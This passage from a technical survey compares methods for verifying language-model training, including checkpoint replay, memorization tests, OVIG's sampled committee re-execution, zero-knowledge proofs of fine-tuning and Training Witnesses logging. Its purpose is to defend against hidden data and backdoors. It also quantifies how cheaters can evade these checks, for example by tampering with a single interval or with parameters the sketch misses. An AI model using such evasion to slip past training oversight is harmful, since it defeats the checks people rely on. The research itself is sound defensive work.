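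The second method works because language models predict text slightly better just after training on it. The verifier takes 1% of the records from each segment and compares how well each checkpoint predicts them with how well it predicts text held out of training. The advantage should be greatest at the checkpoint right after the segment. The test exposes invented checkpoints and can reveal that the trainer did not train on some of the declared data.

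This test can't reveal added data, because the verifier doesn't know which extra text to test. When Choi and colleagues enlarged one segment of a run by 50% with web text, or by 5% with computer code, the test showed nothing unusual. However, the parameters moved further than usual in that segment, and repeating the segment gave a clear mismatch.

The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and also tested the memory effect on public models with up to 1 billion parameters. The two methods together used 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Repeating one of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

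Choi and colleagues say that their methods don't detect small additions and so can't yet find inserted backdoors. The methods also don't cover reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't commit in advance to data that doesn't exist yet. The verifier has to see the training data, code and model, which many companies would refuse to share.

### OVIG

Su and colleagues designed OVIG for customers who pay an outside company to fine-tune a model. It accepts the company's work by default and repeats only a random sample:

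1. The customer publishes root hashes of the starting model and the dataset, along with the training settings and random seeds. These determine the batch for every step.
2. The company trains the model and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Afterwards, it publishes a root hash covering the checkpoints and another for the finished model.
3. A random value that did not exist until then selects the intervals to check.
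4. A committee repeats those intervals. If a majority accepts every result, the company is paid. Otherwise it loses the payment and a deposit.

The committee allows for rounding by comparing the next batch's gradients at its own checkpoint and the company's. It looks at the full range of differences across the parameters, since the average could be small even if a few of them differed greatly. Su and colleagues measured the differences between honest runs on ten types of GPU and set the limits at three times those values. When they reused limits from one dataset on another, the committee wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals.

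They tested attackers who knew the limits and kept their changes within them. Without any check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Under OVIG's limits, it changed none. Limits based on proof-of-learning's distance measure were much looser when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, and the attack then succeeded every time. With Choi and colleagues' memory test, the attack still changed 86% of the targeted predictions.

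These results apply only to intervals that the committee repeats. In the researchers' example, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals, and the committee repeats 25. A company that cheats in a single interval therefore has a 95% chance of escaping detection. One interval may be enough for an attack, because in a separate experiment, manipulating 100 of a run's 10,000 steps changed a chosen prediction but barely affected the model's overall accuracy.

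The deposit is meant to make such a gamble unprofitable. Under Su and colleagues' formula, an attack worth $1 million to the company would require a deposit of about $21 million if cheating has a 5% chance of detection and honest work has a 0.5% chance of rejection. Their example uses a deposit of $493. Deposits could discourage a company from skipping work to save money, but they are unlikely to stop a well-funded attacker who wants a backdoor in a valuable model.

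Having a committee of five repeat 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computation needed for training. The checkpoints took up 46 gigabytes, while saving one after every step would have taken about 91 terabytes. In these tests, the company trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. OVIG requires most committee members to be honest, and it doesn't keep the data private from them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

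A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. The verifier checks a short mathematical proof instead of repeating the calculation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and others with defining such proofs for training and describes a later system, Kaizen, that combines the proofs of many steps. *zkDL* (2023) presents a system for deep neural networks that can prove different layers and steps together.

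Producing these proofs takes far more computation than training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that fine-tuning with adapters is the natural place to start. An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed, so there is much less to prove.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes this approach. The trainer first publishes a Merkle root of the dataset, in which each leaf covers an example, its label and a note of its source, licence and processing. There are two ways to tie a batch to that root:

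- In public sampling, the trainer and the verifier share a random seed. The verifier uses it to work out which records belong in each batch, and the trainer supplies their inclusion proofs.
- In private sampling, the trainer keeps the positions secret. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the trainer knows valid inclusion proofs for every record in the batch, without revealing the records or their positions.

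For each training step, the trainer then proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the new parameters follow from the old ones under the declared settings. Each proof includes hashes of the model before and after the step, so the proofs form a chain. The trainer combines them into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

Because the proof covers every step, an attacker can't rely on the verifier choosing the wrong sample. One undeclared document would break the chain. Rounding is also less of a problem, because the proof uses whole-number arithmetic that gives the same result on every processor. But it replaces some functions with approximations and accepts small errors within a declared limit, which raised the fine-tuned models' perplexity by 2–3%.

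The main obstacle is speed. Proving one step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so a run of 10,000 steps would need 47 to 87 hours of proving, though several machines could share the work. The proof also doesn't cover the original model, so a valid proof of fine-tuning won't reveal a backdoor that was already there. The published formula for the leaves also has the same flaw as Dahme's, since nothing marks where the example ends and the label begins.

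Some systems with similar names prove much less. The "proof of training" in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows how well a committed model scores on a chosen set of texts. It doesn't cover the training steps, so it can't show which data the developer used, and the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the model trained.

### Proving that a document was not used

A verifier can prove that a trainer used a document by verifying one step whose batch contained it, but proving that the trainer didn't use it requires accounting for every step, because any unchecked step could have included it. The verifier also has to consider the model's starting parameters, since they may come from earlier training. A passage can also appear inside other documents, so a dataset that lacks a particular file may still contain its text.

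*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system designed to answer both kinds of question. A recording program runs alongside the training program on the trainer's computers. At every step, it records hashes of the batch and of the model before and after the update, then signs the record and links it to the previous one.

Hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow, so the program first compresses them by multiplying each table of parameters by a fixed random table. The result, called a sketch, is much smaller but still changes when almost any group of parameters changes. The program also hashes the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its updates.

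Once the record of a step is complete, the program uses a random number derived from it to determine whether to repeat the step, which happens about 1% of the time. The trainer can't know whether a step will be repeated before committing to it. The program repeats the step with the same compiled code on the trainer's own machines, which avoids most of the differences between processors. The verifier then only needs to check the finished record.

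To make the text searchable, the program hashes every overlapping window of a fixed length, such as 32 tokens. To check whether the trainer used an article, someone can hash its windows and look for those hashes in the record. Different windows occasionally have the same hash, so a match might be a coincidence. But the same window always gives the same hash, so if there is no match, that exact text wasn't in any recorded batch.

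The search misses paraphrases, translations and passages shorter than the window. It would help check whether a model had learned from a known set of poisoned documents, but it would be of little use against Poison Fountain, because its text keeps changing.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. They report that it detects added, removed or swapped text with near certainty, in any amount known to poison a model.

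However, they spread the changes evenly through the run. If the program repeats 1% of steps, it has about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 false steps, but only a 5% chance if there are five. The same limit applies to claims that a text was not used. The record covers every declared batch, but if the trainer secretly used different text in a handful of steps, a search of the record would probably not find that text, and the record would probably pass the check.

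The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker in the worst case, where an attacker alters parameters directly in a way that doesn't affect the sketch and leaves the optimizer state alone. Even when the program repeats the altered step, it compares only one randomly chosen parameter in full. If the attacker changed 1,000 of 2 billion parameters, the chance of detection would be 0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000, or one in 200 million. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this weakness in a 100-million-parameter model, and the sketch detected every version they plotted. Training on undeclared text would normally change the optimizer state too, so it would be easier to catch.

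The system depends on the recording program, which runs on computers the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or change it. In principle, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but it would be slower. They also make no claim about the model's starting parameters, which they leave the verifier to inspect. A developer could therefore train on private data before starting the recording and produce an accurate record that omits this data. Choi and colleagues propose requiring starting parameters derived from a public seed, which would prevent this for a model trained from scratch. For a fine-tuned model, the verifier would also need a record of the original training.
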